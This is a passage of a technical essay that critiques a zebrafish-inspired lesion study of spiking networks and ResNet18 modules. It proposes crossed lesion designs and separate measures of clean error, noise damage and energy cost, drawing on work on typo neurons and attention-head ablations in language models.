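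The forecasts may be poor partly because the task is too hard. With the constants usually chosen for the Lorenz system, a small error grows about 2.5-fold per unit of time. Li and colleagues don't report how long each of the 100 steps lasts. If a step lasts 0.01 units, the forecast covers one unit and should be feasible. If a step lasts 0.1 units, the forecast covers ten, so a small error grows more than 8,000-fold and good forecasts are close to impossible.

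### From fish to photographs

Li and colleagues then tested whether the two proposed functions would be useful in an ordinary image classifier. They trained two modified versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 alongside an unmodified baseline.

The ns_TIN version has a gate after the network's second stage. The gate averages each of 128 channels over the image, reduces the averages to two values, and rounds each value to on or off. These two values determine how much the gate strengthens or weakens each channel. They have only four possible combinations, so the gate can adjust the channels in at most four ways.

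The superficial_TIN version has a recurrent module after the first stage. The module passes information between positions in the image, multiplies the result by 0.3, and adds it to the original signal.

Neither design follows from the lesion results. A low spike count with some loss of accuracy could come from a gate, a relay or a unit that supplies a constant. A gate that works well would be useful, but it would be only weak evidence that ns_TIN acts as a gate.

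Li and colleagues tested the gate by skipping more and more of the processing in the last two stages of the trained networks.

| Budget | Baseline accuracy | With gate | Baseline's fall | Fall with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.48% | 85.48% | – | – |
| 75% | 65.91% | 71.71% | 18.57 | 13.77 |
| 50% | 32.93% | 36.90% | 51.55 | 48.58 |
| 25% | 31.44% | 31.80% | 53.04 | 53.68 |

To test the recurrent module, they added random noise to the images. In the table below, σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

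| Noise σ | Baseline accuracy | With recurrent module | Baseline's fall | Fall with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.48% | 86.24% | – | – |
| 0.02 | 81.92% | 82.40% | 2.56 | 3.84 |
| 0.04 | 70.63% | 73.39% | 13.85 | 12.85 |
| 0.06 | 56.15% | 61.82% | 28.33 | 24.42 |
| 0.08 | 42.91% | 49.92% | 41.57 | 36.32 |

The modified networks were more accurate in every row. But they also started 1.00 and 1.76 points ahead, so the last two columns better show how well each network withstood the stress. By that measure, the gate did slightly worse than the baseline at the smallest budget, and the recurrent module did worse at the lowest noise level.

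Li and colleagues score each test by dividing each drop in accuracy by the size of the stress, then averaging the results. Lower scores are better. The gate lowered the budget score from 82.70 to 74.60, and about four fifths of that improvement comes from the 75% setting. The recurrent module lowered the noise score from 366.51 to 343.56, with most of the benefit at the two highest noise levels.

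The budget test is an odd measure of energy efficiency. It skips parts of a trained network without retraining it, which is a lesion, so it measures how well the classifier tolerates damage to its later stages. ResNet18 has no spikes to count, and Li and colleagues did not measure the energy either version used. They therefore evaluated the module they had derived from the energy score with something closer to a robustness test.

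Li and colleagues also tested each module under only one kind of stress. They didn't test the gated network with noise or the recurrent one with a reduced budget. Both modules may help under both conditions, which would make them two ways of improving the same classifier. The claim that they do different jobs depends on the two missing tests.

### Would the lead survive another training run?

Li and colleagues report using one random seed, 42, for all three classifiers. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, so changing it gives a slightly different network.

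Ordinary accuracy usually differs little between random seeds. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard trained the final stages of a ResNet50 on ImageNet with 50 seeds and got accuracies between 75.25% and 75.69%. The differences were larger on CIFAR-10, the dataset that Li and colleagues used.

Accuracy under stress can vary more. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which describes a method for making image classifiers more robust, eight ResNet-18 seeds scored between 68.2% and 68.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but between 34.2% and 37.6% on corrupted ones. Without the highest-scoring seed, the range on corrupted photographs would be less than half as wide. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a gap of 83 percentage points between the best and worst of ten seeds, but on a stricter measure, the share of inputs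 for which a proof guarantees that no small change will alter the answer.

The recurrent module's lead of 7.01 points at the highest noise level is about twice the range across the eight seeds in *Suppress and Diversify*, so it may well be real. The leads of 0.48 points at the lowest noise level and 0.36 at the smallest budget could easily come from sampling error in a test set of only 10,000 images, even without variation between seeds. The 5.80-point lead at the 75% budget is harder to judge because it depends on how a particular trained network responds to a lesion, which varied greatly among Keskin's spiking networks.

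Differences in when training stopped could also account for a lead of a point or two. Li and colleagues planned 200 epochs but stopped training after ten epochs without improvement, so the three networks may have stopped at different points, well before the end of the schedule. The baseline's 84.48% is low for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where standard training usually gives around 95%.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison needs a baseline with the same number of parameters. This is probably not the most important omission because, judging from their descriptions, the gate adds fewer than a thousand weights and the recurrent module perhaps tens of thousands, while ResNet18 has about 11 million. A more informative control would put a module of the same size but a different design in the same place. If that module helped just as much, the improvement would not be due to the zebrafish-inspired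 design.

### What is left of the proposal

The raw measurements are still useful. Removing the two ns_TIN nodes raised the error by 11% but reduced spikes by less than 6%, and it did about 40% more damage per node than removing superficial_TIN. These results make it reasonable to ask whether ns_TIN is unusual, and comparing it with the other pairs would answer that. Recording spikes alongside errors is also good practice, since it would reveal a component like C.

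The inverse of ESI gives the accuracy lost for each spike saved. Removing ns_TIN raises the error by about 2.0% for every 1% of spikes saved, and removing superficial_TIN raises it by about 1.4%. An engineer who wanted to save spikes would therefore lose less accuracy per spike by removing superficial_TIN, the "stabiliser", though few would accept the total damage. Li and colleagues go beyond this trade-off when they infer that ns_TIN is a gate. They do hedge the biological claims, writing that the results suggest but do not prove that superficial_TIN stabilises the circuit. But the scores are no better evidence for stabilisation than for a large, disruptive lesion.

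A study they cite may offer better evidence for the general idea. *An Adaptive Visuomotor Transformation Reservoir Embedded in the Vertebrate Brain*, a 2025 preprint by Qian and colleagues, also models the zebrafish tectum, but its model turns visual input into signals for movement. Simulated lesions indicated that accuracy and robustness depend on different combinations of interneuron types. *A tectal reservoir implements adaptive visuomotor transformation via serotonergically coordinated push-pull-like mechanisms*, which appears to be a revised version, attributes accuracy to inhibitory interneurons that suppress irrelevant pathways, and noise resistance to excitatory interneurons whose output fibres end in the deep layers.

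That account at least refers to noise, but it divides the cells differently than Li and colleagues did. They defined superficial_TIN by layer, so it may include both excitatory and inhibitory cells, and they removed the excitatory and inhibitory parts of ns_TIN together. If the two kinds of cell have opposing effects, removing both could hide the difference the scores were meant to measure.

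## How could energy cost and robustness be measured as separate effects?

A lesion can make a network less accurate on clean input, change how much energy it uses, and make it more vulnerable to noise. ESI and RSI, the scores that Li and colleagues proposed, both have the loss on ordinary input built into them, so neither can isolate the other two effects. The alternative is to measure each effect directly. Let *E* be the error rate and *S* the spike count, or whatever other resource the researcher cares about. For a component *c*,

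$$\text{clean effect} = E_{\text{without }c}(\text{clean}) - E_{\text{intact}}(\text{clean})$$

$$\text{resource effect} = S_{\text{without }c} - S_{\text{intact}}$$

$$\text{extra noise damage} = \big[E_{\text{without }c}(\text{noisy}) - E_{\text{without }c}(\text{clean})\big] - \big[E_{\text{intact}}(\text{noisy}) - E_{\text{intact}}(\text{clean})\big]$$

Each bracket is the error that noise adds to one network. The extra noise damage is the error added to the lesioned network minus the error added to the intact one.

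Without that subtraction, a researcher who tested only noisy images would misjudge component A in the invented image classifier, whose removal hurts clean and noisy images equally. If removing A or B leaves the spike count alone, the three components come apart completely:

| Component removed | Clean effect | Extra noise damage | Resource effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 20 points | 0 |
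| C | 0 | 0 | +400 spikes |

*Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) applied the same subtraction to pruned image classifiers. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, corrupting the images raised error by roughly 2 percentage points more in the pruned versions than in the original when the researchers had pruned single weights, and by 3 points more when they had pruned whole filters. They also measured how much of a network they could prune while keeping its error within half a point of the original's. On ordinary images, they could remove 98% of the weights from either of two larger networks. On corrupted images, they could remove 95.7% from one but only 80.9% from the other, so testing on ordinary images alone would have hidden a difference in redundancy. However, the researchers retrained the networks after each round of pruning, so these results don't show what the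 removed weights did in the originals.

### Crossing lesions with conditions

A crossed design tests every version of the network under every condition. At a minimum, this means testing the intact and lesioned networks on both clean and noisy input, which gives the four error rates in the formula.

This design also needs random lesions of the same size, because losing any 5% of its units may make a network less robust to noise. The targeted and random lesions can then be compared by how much each increases the performance loss caused by noise.

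One noise level is rarely enough either. Suppose a classifier chooses among ten classes, so that guessing gives 10% accuracy:

| Noise | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without *c* | Extra noise damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | – |
| Mild | 88% | 84% | 4 points |
| Medium | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Severe | 10% | 10% | 0 |

With severe noise, both networks perform at chance, so the lesion seems to make no difference. A researcher who tested only that noise level would conclude that *c* has no effect on robustness.

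A component's effect on robustness can also depend on the kind of noise. *ConwayNet* (2026) describes adding a component instead of removing one. The component is a form of lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress their neighbours. In one type of network, it raised accuracy by more than ten points under two kinds of noise but lowered it under a third kind. A single robustness score for that component would depend on which kinds of noise went into the average.

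### Points or log-odds?

The extra noise damage can change sign when the researcher measures performance on a different scale. The log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers, is a common alternative to accuracy. It stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a fall from 99% to 98% counts for much more than a fall from 51% to 50%.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Cost of noise, points | Cost of noise, log-odds |
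|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 80% | 10 | 0.81 |
| Without A | 80% | 70% | 10 | 0.54 |
| Without B | 90% | 60% | 30 | 1.79 |

Removing A causes no extra noise damage when the damage is measured in points. In log-odds, the extra damage is 0.54 − 0.81 = −0.27, as if losing A had made the network more robust. The right scale depends on the purpose. Points are better when the number of mistakes matters, and log-odds are better when the network is viewed as adding up evidence.

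B's result doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Removing B leaves clean accuracy unchanged but lowers noisy accuracy, so any scale that ranks higher accuracy above lower accuracy will show extra damage under noise. This is much stronger evidence of a role in robustness than a gap of a few points between two lesions that both hurt clean performance.

Accuracy can also hide a lesion's effect when it is near 0% or 100%. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 Small on 200 additions, where it got none right, and on copying a repeated word sequence, where it got 99.5% right. No lesion could lower the addition score, and on the copying task a lesion could make the model much less confident without changing any of its answers. Huang therefore compared lesions by the log-probability of the correct answer, which could still change on both tasks.

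### Lesioning "typo neurons"

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) ran perhaps the best crossed lesion study of robustness in language models, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They gave ten models dictionary definitions and asked for the word being defined, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". Then they inserted a random letter or digit into an important word of each definition.

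A typo also changes how a model divides a word into tokens. "Young" is one token for some models, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". To separate this effect from that of the typo itself, Tsuji and colleagues made a third set of definitions with no typos but equally fragmented words. They compared each neuron's activity on typos with its activity on the other two sets, using whichever of the two was higher, and defined typo neurons as the 0.5% with the largest increase. They set these neurons to zero and, for comparison, did the same to a random 0.5%.

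They expected the lesion to hurt performance on definitions with typos but not on clean ones, which is the pattern for component B. The table shows the accuracy lost to typos, calculated by subtracting typo accuracy from clean accuracy in their published results.

| Model | Clean accuracy without typo neurons | Cost of a typo, intact | Cost, random neurons removed | Cost, typo neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
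| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73% | 31 | 30 | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87% | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84% | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86% | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 92% | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93% | 4 | 3 | 8 |

Clean accuracy was 100% in every intact model and at least 91% after the random lesions, so removing the typo neurons clearly harmed clean performance. But it increased the accuracy lost to typos in only three of the ten models, all from the Qwen family, by 4 or 5 points. In six models, typos reduced accuracy less after the lesion than before. In most of the models, then, the typo neurons look like component A. Tsuji and colleagues reasonably conclude that these neurons probably also help with general grammar or word structure.

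Even the three Qwen results depend on the measurement scale. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the typo-neuron lesion has to be compared with the random lesion. In the 3B model, a typo lowers the log-odds by 2.28 after the random lesion but by only 0.76 after the typo-neuron lesion. The difference between the lesions also changes sign in the 14B and 32B models, although rounding in the published figures leaves some doubt about the 32B result. The evidence that these neurons protect against typos in particular is therefore weak in all ten models.

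The design has other limits. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once, with one random set of neurons and one typo per definition. They also kept only the definitions that each model had answered correctly and most confidently, so every intact model scores 100% and a disturbance could lower the clean score but not raise it.

They also lesioned attention heads, but accuracy fell too low to measure robustness. Removing the 1.5% of heads in Llama 3.2 1B chosen for their response to typos lowered accuracy to zero with or without typos. The formula then gives an extra typo damage of 0 − 31 = −31 points, which looks like a large gain in robustness only because the model had no correct answers left to lose. Removing random heads left accuracy at 7% on clean definitions, so that was hardly a useful comparison either.

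A result closer to component B comes from human vision. In *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014), Tang, Buia and colleagues briefly showed people whole or partly hidden objects, followed about 75 milliseconds later by a second image meant to interrupt feedback processing in the brain. The interruption significantly impaired recognition of the partly hidden objects but not the whole ones. The second image disrupted a process rather than creating a lesion, and it may have disturbed more than feedback. In a computer model of early vision, *Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities* (2019) reports that stronger feedback helped clean up noisy images but slightly degraded the representation of clean ones. These two effects have opposite signs, so no change of scale could turn them into a uniform benefit.

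A finding of no effect also needs careful interpretation. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a ten-layer model to continue number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers. Disabling four, six or all eight attention heads in one layer barely changed the model's accuracy, and they conclude that recovery from corruption doesn't depend on the heads of any single layer. But they averaged the result over the layers they targeted. If disabling heads lowered accuracy by 30 points in one layer and had no effect in the other nine, the average drop would be only 3 points.

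### Comparing cost at equal performance

The resource effect can also mislead. A network that never fires uses no spikes but does nothing useful, so a lesion that only pushes a network towards silence will look like an energy saving.

To separate a component's effect on energy use from its effect on accuracy, a researcher can measure how many spikes the intact network needs when its error rate matches that of the lesioned network. Suppose the intact network emits 1,000 spikes and misclassifies 10% of images, and that removing a component brings it to 700 spikes and 15% errors. The researcher restores the component and raises every neuron's firing threshold until the error is again 15%. If the network now emits 800 spikes, the lesioned version uses 100 fewer spikes at the same accuracy, which suggests that the component was relatively inefficient. If it emits 600, the lesioned version uses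 100 more, which suggests that the component made the network more efficient. The lesion reduces the original count by 300 spikes in both cases, so that reduction alone can't distinguish them.

Raising thresholds is one way to degrade a network. Another, such as removing random units until the error matches, might give a different result. This correction is unnecessary for component C because removing it raises the spike count without changing the error.

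Networks with similarly high accuracy can differ greatly in energy use. In *Dynamical Alignment*, Chen (2025) turned each input to a spiking network into the path of a simulated oscillator and varied one oscillator setting while keeping the network's design fixed. Accuracy was high in two separate ranges of that setting, with a dip between them. The network used about 4 million spikes in one range and about 20 million in the other.

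### What counts as energy?

Spikes are only part of what a neural computation costs. Sending signals across synapses also takes energy, and biologists commonly estimate that it takes more than the spikes themselves in the mammalian cortex. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, therefore scored their networks on both:

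$$\text{energy} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(\text{average activity}) + \tfrac{2}{3}\,(\text{average synaptic transmission})$$

A connection's transmission is the sending unit's output multiplied by the size of the connection's weight, whether the weight is positive or negative.

Each network had 784 units, one for every pixel in a small image of a handwritten digit. The digits arrived in numerical order from a random starting point, with 0 following 9, so the network could learn what was coming. It could not change the input from the pixels, but it could learn connections through which its units inhibited one another. The equations are

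$$a_t = x_t + W h_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = \max(0, a_t)$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the input from the image, *W* the learned connections, *h<sub>t</sub>* the units' outputs and *a<sub>t</sub>* their total drive.

When Ali and colleagues trained networks to minimise output alone, activity fell a long way, but synaptic transmission rose so much that total energy was higher than in networks trained to minimise the absolute size of the total drive. This happened because a penalty on output does not limit inhibition once a unit is silent. If a unit's pixel supplies 1, inhibition of −1 and inhibition of −10 both silence it, so the output penalty is the same, although the stronger inhibition involves ten times the transmission. A penalty on the absolute size of the total drive is 0 in the first case and 9 in the second.

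A researcher who counted only activity would have called the output-trained networks more efficient. Ali and colleagues report that the overall ranking held when they changed the relative energy use assigned to activity, from zero to ten times as much. A penalty on the weights brought the output-trained networks close to the others in total energy, but through broad inhibition rather than precise predictions.

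Ali and colleagues then lesioned units that seemed to carry predictions by setting their outputs to zero. They found about 17 such units per network by looking for a reliably non-zero drive at the end of the sequence. If the pressure to save energy pulls every unit's drive towards zero, a unit whose drive stays away from zero probably serves a function.

In the intact networks, energy use kept falling as more digits appeared, because the predictions became sharper. In the lesioned networks, it fell after the first digit and then levelled off. Their prediction stayed the same blurred image, close to the median of all the digits, however much of the sequence they had seen. Removing the same number of other units had little effect. The early fall seems to come from a faster mechanism, in which units that respond to surprising input inhibit one another directly.

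The experiment has a size-matched control and measures every step of the sequence, which reveals more about the units' role than a single average would. But it can't separate energy from performance, because low energy was the networks' only training objective. They had no other task, such as naming the digits. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the total drive amounts to predicting the input with its sign reversed. The worse predictions and higher energy use after the lesion were therefore one effect measured in two ways. Training a network to name the digits as well, with a penalty on energy, would allow energy use and task performance to change separately.

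A proposal from July 2026 defines cost differently again. Kulkarni, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure–function relationships*, treat a computation as moving a network from one pattern of activity to another, and measure the input from outside that this requires:

$$C = \int_0^T \lVert u(t)\rVert^2\,dt$$

Here *u*(*t*) is the external input at time *t*, and the researcher looks for the input that reaches the target pattern at time *T* with the smallest *C*. Patterns that fade quickly cost more to produce because the input has to keep replacing what is lost. In the simplest case, a pattern that fades at rate *k* costs

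$$\frac{2k}{1 - e^{-2kT}}$$

per unit of strength. With *T* = 1, that is 1.1 for a slow pattern with *k* = 0.1 and 6.0 for a fast one with *k* = 3.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the idea on a model of the circuit that keeps track of which way a fruit fly is facing. The model has 25 neurons arranged in a ring, with a bump of activity at the current heading. The change that took the least energy was shifting the bump around the ring, which is what the circuit has to do when the fly turns.

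They didn't apply the measure to lesions, but it would be useful for that purpose because the target is fixed, so a lesion can't save energy by making the network fail. If the lesioned network needs more input to reach the same pattern in the remaining units, the missing component was reducing the energy needed to reach it. However, the measure leaves out the energy the network itself uses, and a network could be easy to steer but still fire constantly. The formula also assumes small changes around a steady state, and the result depends on which units can receive input.

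### A memory task in which the goals conflict

Even with a good measure of each effect, energy use and robustness may not be able to vary independently. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows this for a very simple task, in which a network receives a brief pulse and has to output the pulse's size after a delay τ. Many networks can do this, and Qian and Pehlevan compared them by the size of their weights, their total activity and their sensitivity to noise.

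For a linear network, the conflict follows from a short argument:

1. Let *x*(*t*) be the activity of all the neurons at time *t* after a pulse of size 1.
2. Let *q*(*t*) be the effect that a small push to each neuron at that moment would have on the final output.
3. The final output has to be 1, and the activity at any moment of the delay determines it. So *q*(*t*) · *x*(*t*) = 1 throughout the delay.
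4. If the activity is faint, *q*(*t*) must therefore be large. But random noise is also a push, so a large *q*(*t*) means that noise has a large effect on the output.

Adding up the squares of these quantities over time gives an activity cost, *E<sub>x</sub>*, and a noise sensitivity, *E<sub>q</sub>*, which obey

$$E_x E_q \ge \tau^2$$

With a delay of 2, a network with an activity cost of 1 has a noise sensitivity of at least 4. If its activity cost is 0.5, the minimum is 8.

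Small weights and low activity also favour different solutions. The network with the smallest weights holds the memory in one slowly fading pattern of activity that lasts the whole delay. A network with very low activity passes the memory along a chain of neurons, where it starts out weak and grows just in time for the output. For a chain of *m* neurons, the activity cost is roughly proportional to τ/*m* and the weight cost to *m*³/τ², so doubling the chain's length halves the activity cost but makes the weight cost eight times as large.

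In these quiet networks, the patterns that account for most of the activity are not the ones that most affect the output, so a researcher who studied only the most active patterns would miss the most influential ones.

In a lesion study, a correlation between resource effects and extra noise damage is hard to interpret. If the lesions that reduce activity also tend to make a network more sensitive to noise, the same components may handle both energy use and robustness, or the task itself may force the two to vary together. Random lesions in the same network would help show how much of the correlation to expect anyway.

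The inequality only sets a minimum, so a network well above it could improve in both energy cost and robustness at once. A lesion can also appear to improve both by ruining the memory. If the lesioned network outputs only a fraction *g* of the pulse, the same argument gives a minimum of *g*²τ². At *g* = ½ the minimum falls to a quarter, and a silent network, with *g* = 0, can have no activity and no sensitivity to noise. Robustness, like energy cost, should therefore be compared at equal performance.

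This conflict does not necessarily exist in every network. The exact inequality holds for linear networks. In the nonlinear networks that Qian and Pehlevan trained, noise sensitivity still rose roughly in inverse proportion as activity fell, but without a strict limit. They contrast this with feedforward networks, in which information passes through each layer once. Earlier work found that training feedforward networks for robustness to noise tends to favour small weights and low activity, so the two goals support each other. Qian and Pehlevan's networks mostly had to remember only one thing, and the noise was measured in absolute terms. If the ratio of signal to noise matters instead, a network that amplifies both can be a good solution.

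### Do more measures produce more false findings?

Testing a component on many measures raises the chance of a false finding. Suppose a researcher records clean error, two kinds of energy cost and the extra damage at five noise levels, and counts a result as significant if it would occur by chance 5% of the time. If the eight tests are independent, a component with no effect has a 34% chance of producing at least one significant result. Among 100 such components, there would be about 40 false findings.

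The usual correction for running many tests is to lower the p-value threshold for each one. With 800 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.00006. A comparison with 1,000 random lesions can't give a p-value below about 0.001, so the researcher would need about 16,000 random lesions per comparison to reach that threshold.

A cheaper approach is to choose a few components using one part of the data and test them on the rest. Huang did this with the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. The five heads that mattered most on 100 copying examples also stood out on 100 new ones, where removing a head lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for random sets of heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers, and none of the 1,000 sets of either kind did as much damage. (Huang averaged the effects of removing heads one at a time, so the comparison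 says nothing about heads that back each other up.)

The evidence that these heads matter more for copying than for addition was much weaker. The difference was 0.139, and 7.8% of random sets of heads produced a difference at least as large. When Huang repeated the test with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27.4% of random sets matched it. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, heads chosen the same way clearly mattered more for copying.

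Extra noise damage is the same kind of comparison, with noise in place of a second task. It is harder to measure than a simple loss because it combines four error rates instead of two. If each rate has the same independent sampling error, detecting an effect of a given size takes about twice as many test examples. Testing every network on the same images would help, because some of the sampling error would cancel.

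Using more measures does not protect against a faulty lesion. Huang found that a natural way to program the removal of one attention head instead overwrote a slice of the output after the model had mixed all the heads together. The resulting ranking of heads barely correlated with the correct one (0.057), and the two rankings had no top-five heads in common.

The objection is strongest when a researcher scans many measures and then explains whichever one stands out. It is much weaker when the researcher predicts the pattern of results beforehand, because each added measure is then another way for the prediction to fail. Tsuji and colleagues predicted that removing typo neurons would not reduce accuracy on clean text. If they had tested only text with typos, the fall in accuracy would have looked like a success in every model.
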